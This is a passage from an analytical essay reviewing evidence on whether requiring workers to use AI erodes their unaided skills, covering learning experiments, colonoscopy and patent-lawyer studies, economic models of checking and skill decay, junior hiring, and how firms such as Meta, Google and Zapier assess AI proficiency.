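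*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

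A flaw in the first experiment exaggerated the gap. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened participants with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping fell to 10% against 7%, which could easily be chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse once they lost access to the AI. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people perform worse without AI after using it, but the evidence that they give up sooner is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

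These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and pay did not depend on correct answers. Some participants may have resented losing the AI's help and stopped trying, rather than become less able to do fractions. A surprise test long afterwards is better evidence about learning. Fan cites a 2025 study of 120 students in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on such a test after 45 days than those who had studied in the traditional way.

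Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test that everyone took without AI, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. This is a large effect for an educational experiment, and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later, with no AI and no notes, the AI group was still 0.21 standard deviations ahead.

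The later gain is less certain, since a difference that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Students with AI broke the rules more often on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the earlier gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Overall, AI probably helped these students learn, though perhaps by less than the headline figure.

A meta-analysis of 23 studies found that coding assistants moderately raised developers' productivity, by 0.33 standard deviations (summarized in "GenAI coding assistants raise developer productivity but do not improve learning outcomes", in the newsletter *The Commonplace*, 2026). The estimated effect on learning was 0.14 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the results varied widely between studies, and the average effect on learning could be near zero because AI helped some learners and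 hurt others.

### Answers, explanations and time

One explanation for the conflicting results is that people learn when they ask AI to explain things but not when they ask it for answers. All three experiments fit this explanation. Most of Contractor and Reyes's AI users worked with it to understand the topic, and only 9% had it do the work for them. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant used it mainly to get answers. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as those without AI. The four who had AI write all the code averaged 39%. They were also the fastest, but finished only about two and a half minutes sooner than the seven.

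The difficulty is that people chose how to use AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much this can matter:

| How people used the assistant | People | Problems solved later without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had no assistant | 277 | 77% |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had one but did not use it | 37 | 89% |

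The 37 people who ignored the assistant scored 12 percentage points higher than those who never had one. Both groups had worked without AI, so the assistant can hardly have caused the gap. More likely, the people who ignored it were better at fractions or more determined. Such differences could also account for the 11-point gap between those who wanted hints and those who wanted answers. All the groups had scored about the same on a test at the start, but its three easy problems were too few to show much. Liu and colleagues say that the pattern is not necessarily causal. The groups in the other studies are even smaller. In Contractor and Reyes's study, for example, fewer than ten students had AI do all the work.

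Randomised experiments that steer people towards one kind of use provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as written guidance, compulsory note-taking and chatbots that withhold answers. Steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no detectable difference in the other two. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when teachers designed the AI tools for their own courses.

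The experiments show that a tool's design can affect how much people learn, but they don't show that asking for explanations is the reason. Researchers can give someone a chatbot that offers hints, but they can't control how much that person thinks, and a student may click through the hints without reading them. Fan points out that none of the studies randomised how much of the mental work people did themselves. Nearly all the participants were students, and the tools that employers require are rarely built to teach.

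Another possible explanation is whether people used AI to save time. Contractor and Reyes's students had a fixed period and could win money for doing well on the tests. Those with AI spent less of the period writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could and paid them all the same amount. A Chinese study of 26,811 secondary-school students, cited by both Trattner and Contractor and Reyes, fits this explanation. Students who took up AI got better homework marks but worse exam results, and the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Exam results were no worse among students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as everyone else.

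If time is what matters, the kind of mandate matters too. A worker who has to triple his output is in much the same position as Shen and Tamkin's programmers and will be tempted to take the AI's answer and move on, while one with a free afternoon to explore a tool is closer to the Middlebury students.

Effort may matter less than either explanation assumes. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, although they spent less time and typed less. But those who practised with the tool did no better than people who had only been shown a cover letter written by AI. Seeing a good example seems to have taught people most of what practising with the tool did, and an employer could provide such examples at little cost.

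### Endoscopists before and after AI

Most of the evidence about people who already had a skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Any loss of skill would show in how well doctors do when the software is off.

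A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A Norwegian trial found neither a gain nor a loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026).

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
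|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 3,274 were without AI |
| Comparison | Before AI arrived, and after it arrived while doctors used it for other patients | Before doctors had AI, and after they had used it and then lost it |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
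| Before and after, without AI | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |

Neither study assigned doctors to AI at random, and neither had a comparison group of doctors who never used it. In the Polish clinics, anything else that changed at the same time, such as patient mix or workload, could have caused some of the fall. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a warning that should be investigated, not as an established effect.

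The Norwegian trial has the same weakness. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so they should have improved even without AI. But their results barely changed once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. AI may have done no harm, or it may have slowed their progress. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes their results unreliable.

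The finding of "no deskilling" among experienced doctors is also less reassuring than it sounds. The trial's margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain was left.

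The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, whose size doctors judged by eye, while much of the benefit of AI in the trial that Sánchez reviews came from smaller adenomas. If doctors who rely on AI stop looking for the smallest growths, the Norwegian results would not show it. Pedersen and colleagues defend the 5 mm threshold, arguing that very small growths seldom become dangerous.

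Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured how they did without it, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Reliance on the software may wear off once doctors stop using it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up while they were using it for other patients, so the evidence from that situation is mixed. If the timing explanation is right, it should worry employers who require AI. Their staff use it nearly all the time and work without it only when it fails, so, like the Polish doctors, they have no long break in which their reliance could wear off.

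### Lawyers tested without the tool

The best trial of working professionals involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Autor (2025) registered the design in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* in May 2025, a few days after the trial began. A randomly chosen group of lawyers got a specialised AI drafting tool, with training, for both their daily work and the test tasks, while the rest worked as usual. Experts who did not know which lawyers had used AI graded the drafts.

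The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026) reports a study in which lawyers using an AI tool wrote drafts 0.34 standard deviations better than a control group's after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. When everyone then worked without the tool, the lawyers who had been using it still did better, by 0.32 standard deviations. On average, three months of AI use had improved their unaided work.

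The improvement was uneven. Senior lawyers kept an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers, who had gained most while they had the tool, included more good performers and more poor ones. Contractor and Reyes summarise the trial as showing an improvement for seniors and none for juniors. A firm that looked only at assisted work would have concluded that the juniors had benefited most.

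Autor and his colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into skill of their own. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found similar evidence among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users but not among those who had competed in elite contests. The study was observational, so the elite users may simply have practised with more discipline.

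The patent-lawyer trial tested the tool and the training together, so a firm that bought only the tool might not get the same result. Some of the investigators worked at Google, the firms drafted patents for it, and, according to the registered plan, the AI group was larger partly because of Google's goals for signing up users. The graders didn't know who had used AI, which protects against some of the bias that Google's involvement could cause.

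In a study by four University of Minnesota professors, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students pulled together source materials, some using AI, and then applied the materials to a client's problem without it. Those who had used AI in the first step did better in the second. This may not show a gain in skill, because the second step built on the first and they may have had better notes rather than better reasoning. A new case with new materials would have been a fairer test. In the last step, everyone revised their memos with AI, and some of the students with the strongest drafts made them worse.

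There appears to be no comparable trial of working software engineers, who face the most mandates. Shen and Tamkin tested one short session, and the Microsoft survey relied on developers' own accounts. A longer trial would be hard to run. METR struggled to find developers who would do part of their work without AI, and those who refuse to work without it may be the ones whose skills have changed most.

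### Access is not compulsion

No researchers in these studies randomly required some workers to use AI, let others choose, and later tested both groups without it. Instead, they gave some people access to AI, changed how the tool behaved, provided training, or observed what happened when clinics introduced it. Shen and Tamkin came closest by prompting their AI group to use the assistant, but this lasted 35 minutes and about a third of the group never asked it to write any code. About 30% of the Middlebury students who could use AI did not.

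A mandate could harm workers' skills more than access alone. It applies to people who would otherwise have done the work by hand and might have learned more that way. It can also stop workers from deciding when to practise. A programmer who would have written one module herself to learn how it works may not feel able to if the company counts her AI use. If the mandate comes with a higher output target, it also leaves her less time to study the AI's answers.

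A mandate could also do less harm to skills, or improve them. The workers at the medical-device company who sent filler queries to reach their quota were still doing their real work themselves, so the queries took up time but probably did little harm to their skills. A requirement that came with training and several months of practice would resemble the patent-lawyer trial, in which senior staff improved. The difference in results between senior and junior lawyers also suggests that the same rule could help some workers in an office and hold back others.

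An employer could find out which of these happens by introducing a rule at different times in different teams and testing people without AI before and after. The medical-device company staggered its quota change across teams, but nobody tested what its staff could do without the assistant.

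## When the loss of a skill matters, and who pays for it

An employer that ran such a test and found that its staff had got worse at working alone would still have to decide whether that mattered. For a lost skill to count against a mandate, five things have to be true:

1. Sustained AI use weakens what workers can do unaided.
2. The mandate removes practice that workers would otherwise have kept.
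3. The skill is still worth something, because workers need it to check AI's output, take over when AI fails or is unavailable, train juniors or change jobs.
4. The new skills that workers gain from using AI do not make up for the loss.
5. The employer does not bear the full cost.

Critics need the last premise to raise an objection rather than just give advice. An employer that bore all the harm from losing a skill would already have good reason to protect it, and critics could only warn that the employer had miscalculated.

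### How fast an unused skill fades

The experiments and colonoscopy studies make it plausible, but do not establish, that AI weakens skills people already have. Research on people who stop using a skill altogether is clearer. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 53 studies and estimates that, without practice, half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for a mental skill and about 106 days for a physical one. Workers under a mandate rarely stop practising completely, so their skills should fade more slowly. Very highly trained people may lose little; abacus experts, for instance, keep a mental version of the abacus. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the risk depends on how people use AI.

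*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which more AI assistance always lowers workers' skill in the long run. This result follows from the assumption that AI's help and the worker's own effort are perfect substitutes, so workers do less, and get less practice, whenever AI does more. Skill need not decline in practice, since the senior patent lawyers did better unaided after three months with AI.

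Nobody has measured how much practice a mandate removes beyond what workers would have given up anyway. A mandate that only counts log-ins probably removes very little, while an output target that workers can reach only with AI removes much more. But people also give up practice without being told to, and a mandate is responsible only for the loss beyond that. Pilots who seldom fly by hand, for example, lose confidence, so they prefer the automation and practise even less.

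A company-wide rule also makes everyone lose practice at the same time. The consulting firm BCG calls this "distributed de-skilling" and regards it as a flaw in how a company organises work. When AI use is voluntary, a team usually includes a few people who still work without it and can help their colleagues, but a successful mandate makes them use it too.

### What the old skill is still for

UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets. The firm did not discover that its accountants had lost the skill until a client found errors in their manual reports. It had to hire the software provider to fix the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the work. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the firm relied on it much as a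 firm might rely on AI.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible way AI can harm learning and, in principle, the easiest to repair, because people can resume the practice they dropped. This is true only where someone tests people without the tool, as medical schools do but the accounting firm did not.

Defenders of mandates can reply that AI keeps improving, so fewer tasks need the old skill each year. The evidence from 2026 supports them. AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. Waymo's cars complete rides without a driver and crash less often than human drivers do. The company that doubled its output also moved much of its code review to software. Protecting a skill that will be useless in three years would waste the worker's time and the employer's money.

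Alva Taylor, who studies business strategy at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, answers that people give better AI harder problems, so it will always struggle with some tasks. He is probably right that failures will continue, but that doesn't mean the old skill will help people catch them. Someone who can write a sorting routine by hand may be no better at spotting a flaw in a system that an agent designed.

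How far better models make up for a lost skill depends on what the skill is for. Better models reduce the need for checking, and so the need to train juniors to check. They don't prevent outages, though a worker can often wait an hour or switch to another vendor. They also don't help when an employer rations the tool, as Accenture did in October. For someone changing jobs, the old skill is worth what the next employer will pay for it, which may fall quickly.

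### What a tenth of the work would buy

Suppose an employer reserves 10% of tasks for unaided practice. AI saves 20 on each task it does, in whatever currency, so the practice costs an average of 2 a task. AI fails on 2% of tasks, a failure that nobody notices costs 200, and practice raises the share of failures that workers catch from 40% to 90%. The return is 0.02 × 200 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 2 a task, so the practice just breaks even. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the failure rate:

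| AI fails on | Cost of practice per task | Return per task | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of tasks | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | +8 |

A hospital or a bank might lose 2,000 from a missed failure, in which case practice pays off at any failure rate above 0.2%. If better AI saves 40 a task, however, practice costs twice as much and the break-even rate doubles from 2% to 4%. As AI improves, the case for practice weakens because AI fails less often and each hour without it costs more.

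More reliable AI could also strengthen the case for practice, if people who almost never see a failure stop looking for one. If people without practice caught 10% of failures instead of 40%, practice would break even at a failure rate of 1.25%.

The catch rate is the least certain number in the example. If doing a tenth of the work without AI raised it only from 40% to 50%, AI would have to fail on 10% of tasks before the practice was worthwhile. An employer could measure its own catch rate by planting errors in AI output and counting how many its staff find.

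In this example, whether practice is worthwhile for the employer also depends on who pays for failures. At a failure rate of 4%, practice returns 4 for a cost of 2, so it is worth having. But if customers bear 60% of the damage from each failure, the employer gets back only 1.6 and will sensibly skip the practice.

### Why better AI can mean less checking

James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Taylor model how this happens inside a firm in their working paper *Use It or Slowly Lose It* (2026). Shumsky and Taylor explain the reasoning in the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. They assume that workers choose whether to check AI's output and that, in a large organisation, workers don't bear the full cost of the errors they let through, so the firm has to pay them to stay alert.

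A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Correct work is worth 100 to the firm and incorrect work nothing. Checking fixes any error but takes effort that the worker values at 1. The firm can't see whether he checked, so it pays a bonus for correct work. He gets that bonus without checking whenever the AI is right, so checking is worthwhile for him only if the error rate times the bonus is at least 1.

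| AI is wrong | Bonus needed | Profit if the firm pays for checking | Profit if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2 | 98 | 50 |
| 20% | 5 | 95 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 95 |
| 2% | 50 | 50 | 98 |

As AI's error rate falls from 50% to 10%, the firm's maximum profit falls from 98 to 90, because the cost of vigilance rises faster than the error rate falls. Below 10%, the firm earns more if it stops paying for checks. Shumsky describes the same range, where AI is right often enough that people become inattentive but wrong often enough to do damage, and where improving it can reduce profits.

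Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor then assume that skill decays when people stop checking the AI's work, and that it decays faster for complex work than for simple work. A call centre, where stakes are low and tasks are simple, may rationally let workers lose the skill, while a hospital has strong reasons to keep it. With complex work, firms tend to end up with either non-experts who rely on AI or experts who stay fully involved. Making a skill easier to relearn can even reduce vigilance, because people think they can always relearn it later.

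The result would change if workers faced the consequences of their own errors. The podcast's host says he checks AI output carefully because mistakes in what he publishes reflect badly on him, and Shumsky agrees that the problem disappears in the host's case. The result would also change if automated reviewers caught most errors cheaply, or if AI reliably flagged its uncertain answers.

### Whether new skills replace the old one

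Workers who lose practice at a task may get better at directing AI to do it, but Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that this is often not a good trade, because the new skill depends on the old one. Anyone can learn to spot AI output that is badly formatted or contradicts itself, but noticing that a plausible risk assessment rests on a bad assumption takes knowledge of the market, which people build by struggling with the work themselves.

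He cites an experiment in which about 81% of participants kept following an AI's recommendations after noticing errors in them. This is weak support for his view because the participants had seen the errors. Their problem may have been deference to the machine, which more practice at the task would not necessarily fix. The dependence is more convincing for people who never learned the work than for experts whose skills have slipped, and it probably weakens as checking tools improve.

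### Whom a firm keeps in practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider failures that everyone notices, such as an outage or a case the AI hands back. A firm decides how much of the work to route through a worker who is less good at it than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output today but can build skill for the day the AI fails. In their two-period model, skill in the next period is

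*s* + (1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*)

where *s* is the worker's unaided skill now, *α* the AI's performance when it works, *π* how often it fails and *h* the share of the work that involves the worker. The worker learns at rate *φ* and forgets at rate *γ*. Skill holds steady when the square bracket is zero, which means *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*).

With the rates from one of their numerical examples (*φ* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.3), a worker has to take part in 57% of the work to maintain a skill if AI fails 45% of the time. At a failure rate of 10% the figure is 86%, and at 2% it is 97%. More reliable AI gives people fewer chances to practise taking over, so they have to take part in more of the work to stay ready. On these rates, reserving a tenth of tasks would be far too little to preserve a skill, though the rates are only illustrative and checking AI's work is not the same as working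 unaided.

If workers can't leave, the firm involves its least skilled people most, because they improve fastest and their wages rise least as they improve. It involves workers less as AI becomes more reliable. If workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages, each firm can attract them by offering work that builds skill. This favours people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages most. Novices can get less of this work as a result.

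When workers can change jobs and give little thought to what a job teaches them, firms also invest less in training them than they would if they could not leave, because a rival may get the benefit. In one example, one firm builds skill and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other hires from the same pool without building any and earns 7.73.

All of this is theory, without data from real firms. Singh and colleagues assume that wages reflect unaided skill and that every employer can observe it. But employers mostly see assisted work, and if they can't tell who has kept the skill, workers gain nothing by choosing a firm that preserves it. Their model also leaves out unnoticed errors, the kind that worry Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor.

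### The pool that every employer hires from

Employers have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. A worker under a high output target can't easily do this, because the employer doesn't offer a slower, lower-paid version of the job.

Lovett thinks professions avoided the problem by accident. Firms hired juniors because they needed the junior work done, and the juniors became experts along the way. If AI does that work, each firm that stops hiring juniors keeps the whole saving, while the resulting shortage of experts affects every firm that later needs one. Experienced people available today learned their trade between about 2003 and 2020, so the damage from cuts that began in 2023 would appear between 2030 and 2045.

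The argument applies only where AI takes over the tasks that beginners learn from, where schools can't teach the same things, and where firms hire from a common pool. Lovett expects software, financial analysis and legal research to be more vulnerable than medicine, where regulators require supervised practice.

Labour market data fit the early part of this story. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports payroll data showing that by June 2026, US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. But the OECD thinks language models have played a limited part in young people's difficulties, and the European Central Bank mostly blames a cooling economy. None of these figures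 shows that a profession is running short of experts.

In her own model, juniors can become seniors only by doing tasks that AI does not cover. The number of those tasks keeps falling, so a firm has to reserve some for juniors. Otherwise, in her baseline, it has too few seniors from 2032, which lowers output by only 1.5% by 2035 but by 9% by 2050. These dates depend heavily on how fast AI absorbs experts' judgement, which she says is the number she knows least about. She also estimates that workers had paid for 93% of the expertise that AI now replaces, so much of the loss falls on them.

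AI does not have to reduce junior hiring. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which firms that have AI do junior work hire fewer juniors and want them to know more, because someone has to check the output. In the same model, firms that use AI to extend what juniors can do lower the bar for hiring them. An employer that requires workers to use AI can still choose the second approach, but a hiring rule like Shopify's pushes employers towards the first.

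Juniors who are hired may also learn less from colleagues. Paca, in *Rebuilding the Engineering Growth Ladder for an AI-First World*, cites a LeadDev survey in which 38% of engineering leaders agreed that AI had reduced the direct mentoring juniors receive. He suggests having juniors compare two AI-written solutions and defend their choice. This would exercise their judgement but would not teach them to write the solutions themselves.

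Lovett himself names two developments that would overturn the shared-pool argument. One is AI that no longer needs human oversight, which would turn a shortage of experts into a shortage of jobs. The other is new routes into a profession, such as revived apprenticeships. The argument is also a weaker objection to any single mandate than it first appears, because a firm that trains juniors while its rivals don't will lose some of them to those rivals. If the problem is real, professional bodies and regulators are better placed to solve it than individual employers, though they may not solve it completely. In the model from Cai (2026), *The AI Skill Trap*, workers overuse AI because they ignore how this degrades the data it learns from, and even a planner who accounts for that damage does not escape the trap.

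When an employer requires AI, however, the employer decides whether workers rely on it, and the workers bear much of the harm from lost skills. A worker who makes that choice himself at least weighs the effect on his own career. In a 2026 survey covered by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

### Practice without the tool

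Aviation has the most established remedy. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Its rules also require airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres, such as slow flight and stall recovery, by hand in a simulator. But encouragement alone has limits. A 2016 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found that the FAA was not well placed to know how often pilots flew by hand.

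An office can copy only some of this. Flying by hand on a clear day costs an airline very little, since the plane is making the trip anyway, whereas a programmer who writes a module unaided may take several times as long. The training rules bind every airline, so none can save money by skipping the practice, but no such rule covers software firms or consultancies. The simulator is easier to imitate, because an employer could give staff past cases with known answers so they can practise rare failures without putting a customer at risk.

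Some employers already keep part of the work free of AI. Singh and colleagues mention that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. This takes minutes and preserves the habit of thinking about the problem first, but it doesn't require employees to do any whole task without AI, so it does little for their skill at carrying out the solution. Singh and colleagues also list stricter methods from medical training, including AI-free settings and a minimum number of cases that trainees must handle alone before they can use AI. *Don't Let AI Destroy the Skills That Make Your Company Competitive* (Kenny and Pogrebna, 2026) draws on an Australian telecommunications company, a US regional bank and a British advertising agency for ways to preserve expertise.

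An employer can require AI use and still have workers practice without it, if it adjusts its targets. Workers can easily meet Amazon's weekly-use target while doing a tenth of their work without AI. But if an employer demands doubled output, workers who fall behind will be tempted to use AI on the practice tasks too, unless the employer lowers the output target to allow for the slower work.

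## AI proficiency as a job requirement

Some employers now require staff to be good at using AI, regardless of how much they use it. This avoids the worst problem with quotas, which is that staff can meet them by sending filler queries. But judging whether someone uses AI well is much harder than counting queries, which a manager can do without understanding the work.

AI proficiency is skill in choosing tasks for AI, instructing it, checking its output and fitting the result into the work. Several employers also include sharing useful methods with colleagues. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a test of something similar. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they define it as the difference that a person's judgement, actions and knowledge of AI make to the quality and trustworthiness of work done with AI. They exclude knowledge of the job itself. A test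 can do this by supplying every fact, but it is harder in an office, where an accountant who knows tax law will spot AI errors that others miss.

A proficient worker may rarely use AI if few of her tasks suit it. She may also dislike it, and a sceptic may well check its output more carefully than an enthusiast would. Her results can be poor for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak sales territory, while a careless user with an easy job can do well.

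### What would show each part

| Part | Good evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Correct predictions of where the tool will fail | Share of tasks done with AI |
| Instructing | A colleague gets usable work from the same instructions | Number or length of prompts |
| Checking | Finds planted errors and leaves correct statements alone | Time spent reviewing |
| Integrating | Recipients use the work without repairing it | The worker's own estimate of time saved |
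| Sharing methods | Colleagues adopt the method and it works for them | Number of demonstrations given |

Deciding which tasks to use AI for is the hardest part of proficiency to observe, because the software's logs don't record a sensible decision not to use AI. A manager could ask a worker to predict which of ten tasks AI will handle well, then compare the predictions with the results. METR's first trial suggests that even experienced people can be bad at predicting this.

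Checking is easier to test. Peh and colleagues count both the wrong statements that a person corrects and the right ones that the person needlessly changes. Suppose an AI draft contains 10 false statements and 40 true ones. One editor corrects 8 of the false statements and alters 4 of the true ones, while another corrects 9 and alters 24. The usual score for such tasks is

*d′* = *z*(share of errors corrected) − *z*(share of true statements changed)

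where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first editor scores 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.1 and the second 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.0. The second found more errors but is the worse checker, because he distrusts most of what he reads.

### What Meta, Google, Mimecast and Remote assess

In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that their reviews would consider "AI-driven impact" from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) reported that the company called this a "core expectation" and promised to reward exceptional results. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported that by February 2026 managers were assessing how well people used Meta's internal tools to speed up and improve their work. Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*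 (2026) reported that Meta might label about 3% of employees as not meeting expectations, and that they would lose their bonus.

Employees assessed on "AI-driven impact" must get results by using AI, so an engineer's work fixing an expensive fault by hand would not count. Some employees worried that the policy would penalise people in specialised roles, where the tools were less useful.

In September 2026 Meta stopped grading employees on AI usage and dropped the label "AI Native," according to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026), which summarises reports by WIRED and The Information. Under the new guidance, outcomes "can be supported by AI or other means." In July about two dozen employees had sued over the company's May layoffs, which they said penalised people on medical or parental leave who had no way to run up AI use. Meta denies this, and a spokesperson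 said the "AI Native" label had never played a part in evaluations.

In 2025 a Google spokesperson denied that the company considered AI use in reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. But according to later Business Insider reporting, relayed in People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, Google had added AI use to the job requirements of some software engineers, and managers had told some non-technical staff that it would count in their reviews. One employee said that senior staff had to show deeper fluency than juniors. Managers at Google have discretion over the evaluation, so two engineers with the same habits could be rated differently. Some sales staff had informal weekly quotas, which measure only how often they use AI.

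The cybersecurity company Mimecast includes AI in its reviews but gives no credit for time saved or for how much employees use it. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, told Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, that what counts is the value people create and how they rethink the work. This is defensible, since saved time has little value until the worker does something useful with it. But Mimecast also sends managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and Seamans says that people without an "AI-native mindset" would tend to fall short of expectations. Managers who receive these reports and have to assess mindset could easily end up rating how often employees use AI and how enthusiastic they are about it.

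Coalition Technologies, a marketing and web design agency, pays bonuses for time savings, which Mimecast ignores. Human Resources Director's *Before rewarding AI use, this company had to prove it worked first* (2026) reports that the agency has 16 years of performance data for each position. It can therefore show that a nine-hour task now takes three hours, and it bases the bonus on the measured saving. Most employers lack such records and usually rely on workers' own estimates of the time saved, which the METR trials showed can be very wrong.

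Remote, which sells human-resources software, gave its roughly 2,000 employees five paid hours to take an AI course. Anyone who skipped it would not be rated "meeting expectations" in their next review, and chief executive Job van der Voort told Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO made employee to take a five-hour AI course*, that everybody took it. The rule is fair in that anyone can meet it and knows when they have. But completing the course is weak evidence of proficiency, and five hours of training cannot guarantee that staff are "not going to make basic mistakes", as van der Voort claims. In *Employer Expectations*, Varry, Lunn and Arunachalam interviewed 18 people involved in hiring for computing jobs, and some thought a portfolio of projects showed more than a certificate.

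### Rating scales and career ladders

Zapier, which sells automation software, has published two versions of a scale that it uses mainly to assess job candidates. In the 2025 version, the lowest of four levels, "Unacceptable," covered people who were "resistant to AI tools or skeptical of value." Because this rated an attitude, a candidate who had tested a tool carefully and found it useless would have received the same rating as one who refused to try it. *The Problem With "AI Fluency"* argues that real AI literacy includes knowing when not to use AI, and that corporate scales promote the opposite.

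The 2026 version is much better. St.Dic (2026), in *One year later*, gives separate examples for each department and adds accountability for AI's output as something to assess. For the human-resources team, she lists scepticism as a fault when it is "untested, not informed," which leaves room for people who have tried the tools and have reasons to avoid them. These are the levels for engineers:

| Level | Zapier's description | What an engineer would do to earn it |
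|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | "lightweight assist inside a mostly unchanged workflow" | Ask for snippets, debugging help or summaries and nothing more |
| Capable | Regular use across "implementation, debugging, testing, and documentation" | Use AI at most stages, show a benefit and know where each tool breaks down |
| Adoptive | "AI fundamentally changes how they engineer" | Build tools or routines that help colleagues, with checks included |
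| Transformative | AI is "part of the operating model" | Reorganise how a team writes, reviews and delivers code |

The top level rewards authority as well as skill, since a junior engineer can't reorganise a team's work however well she uses AI. The description for engineers first mentions validating output at the third level, although Zapier expects data staff to do it at the second. St.Dic writes that the "slope" of a candidate's progress matters even more than their current level. Judging by slope makes sense for predicting how someone will adapt, but it penalises a person who found a good method eight months ago and has had no reason to change it.

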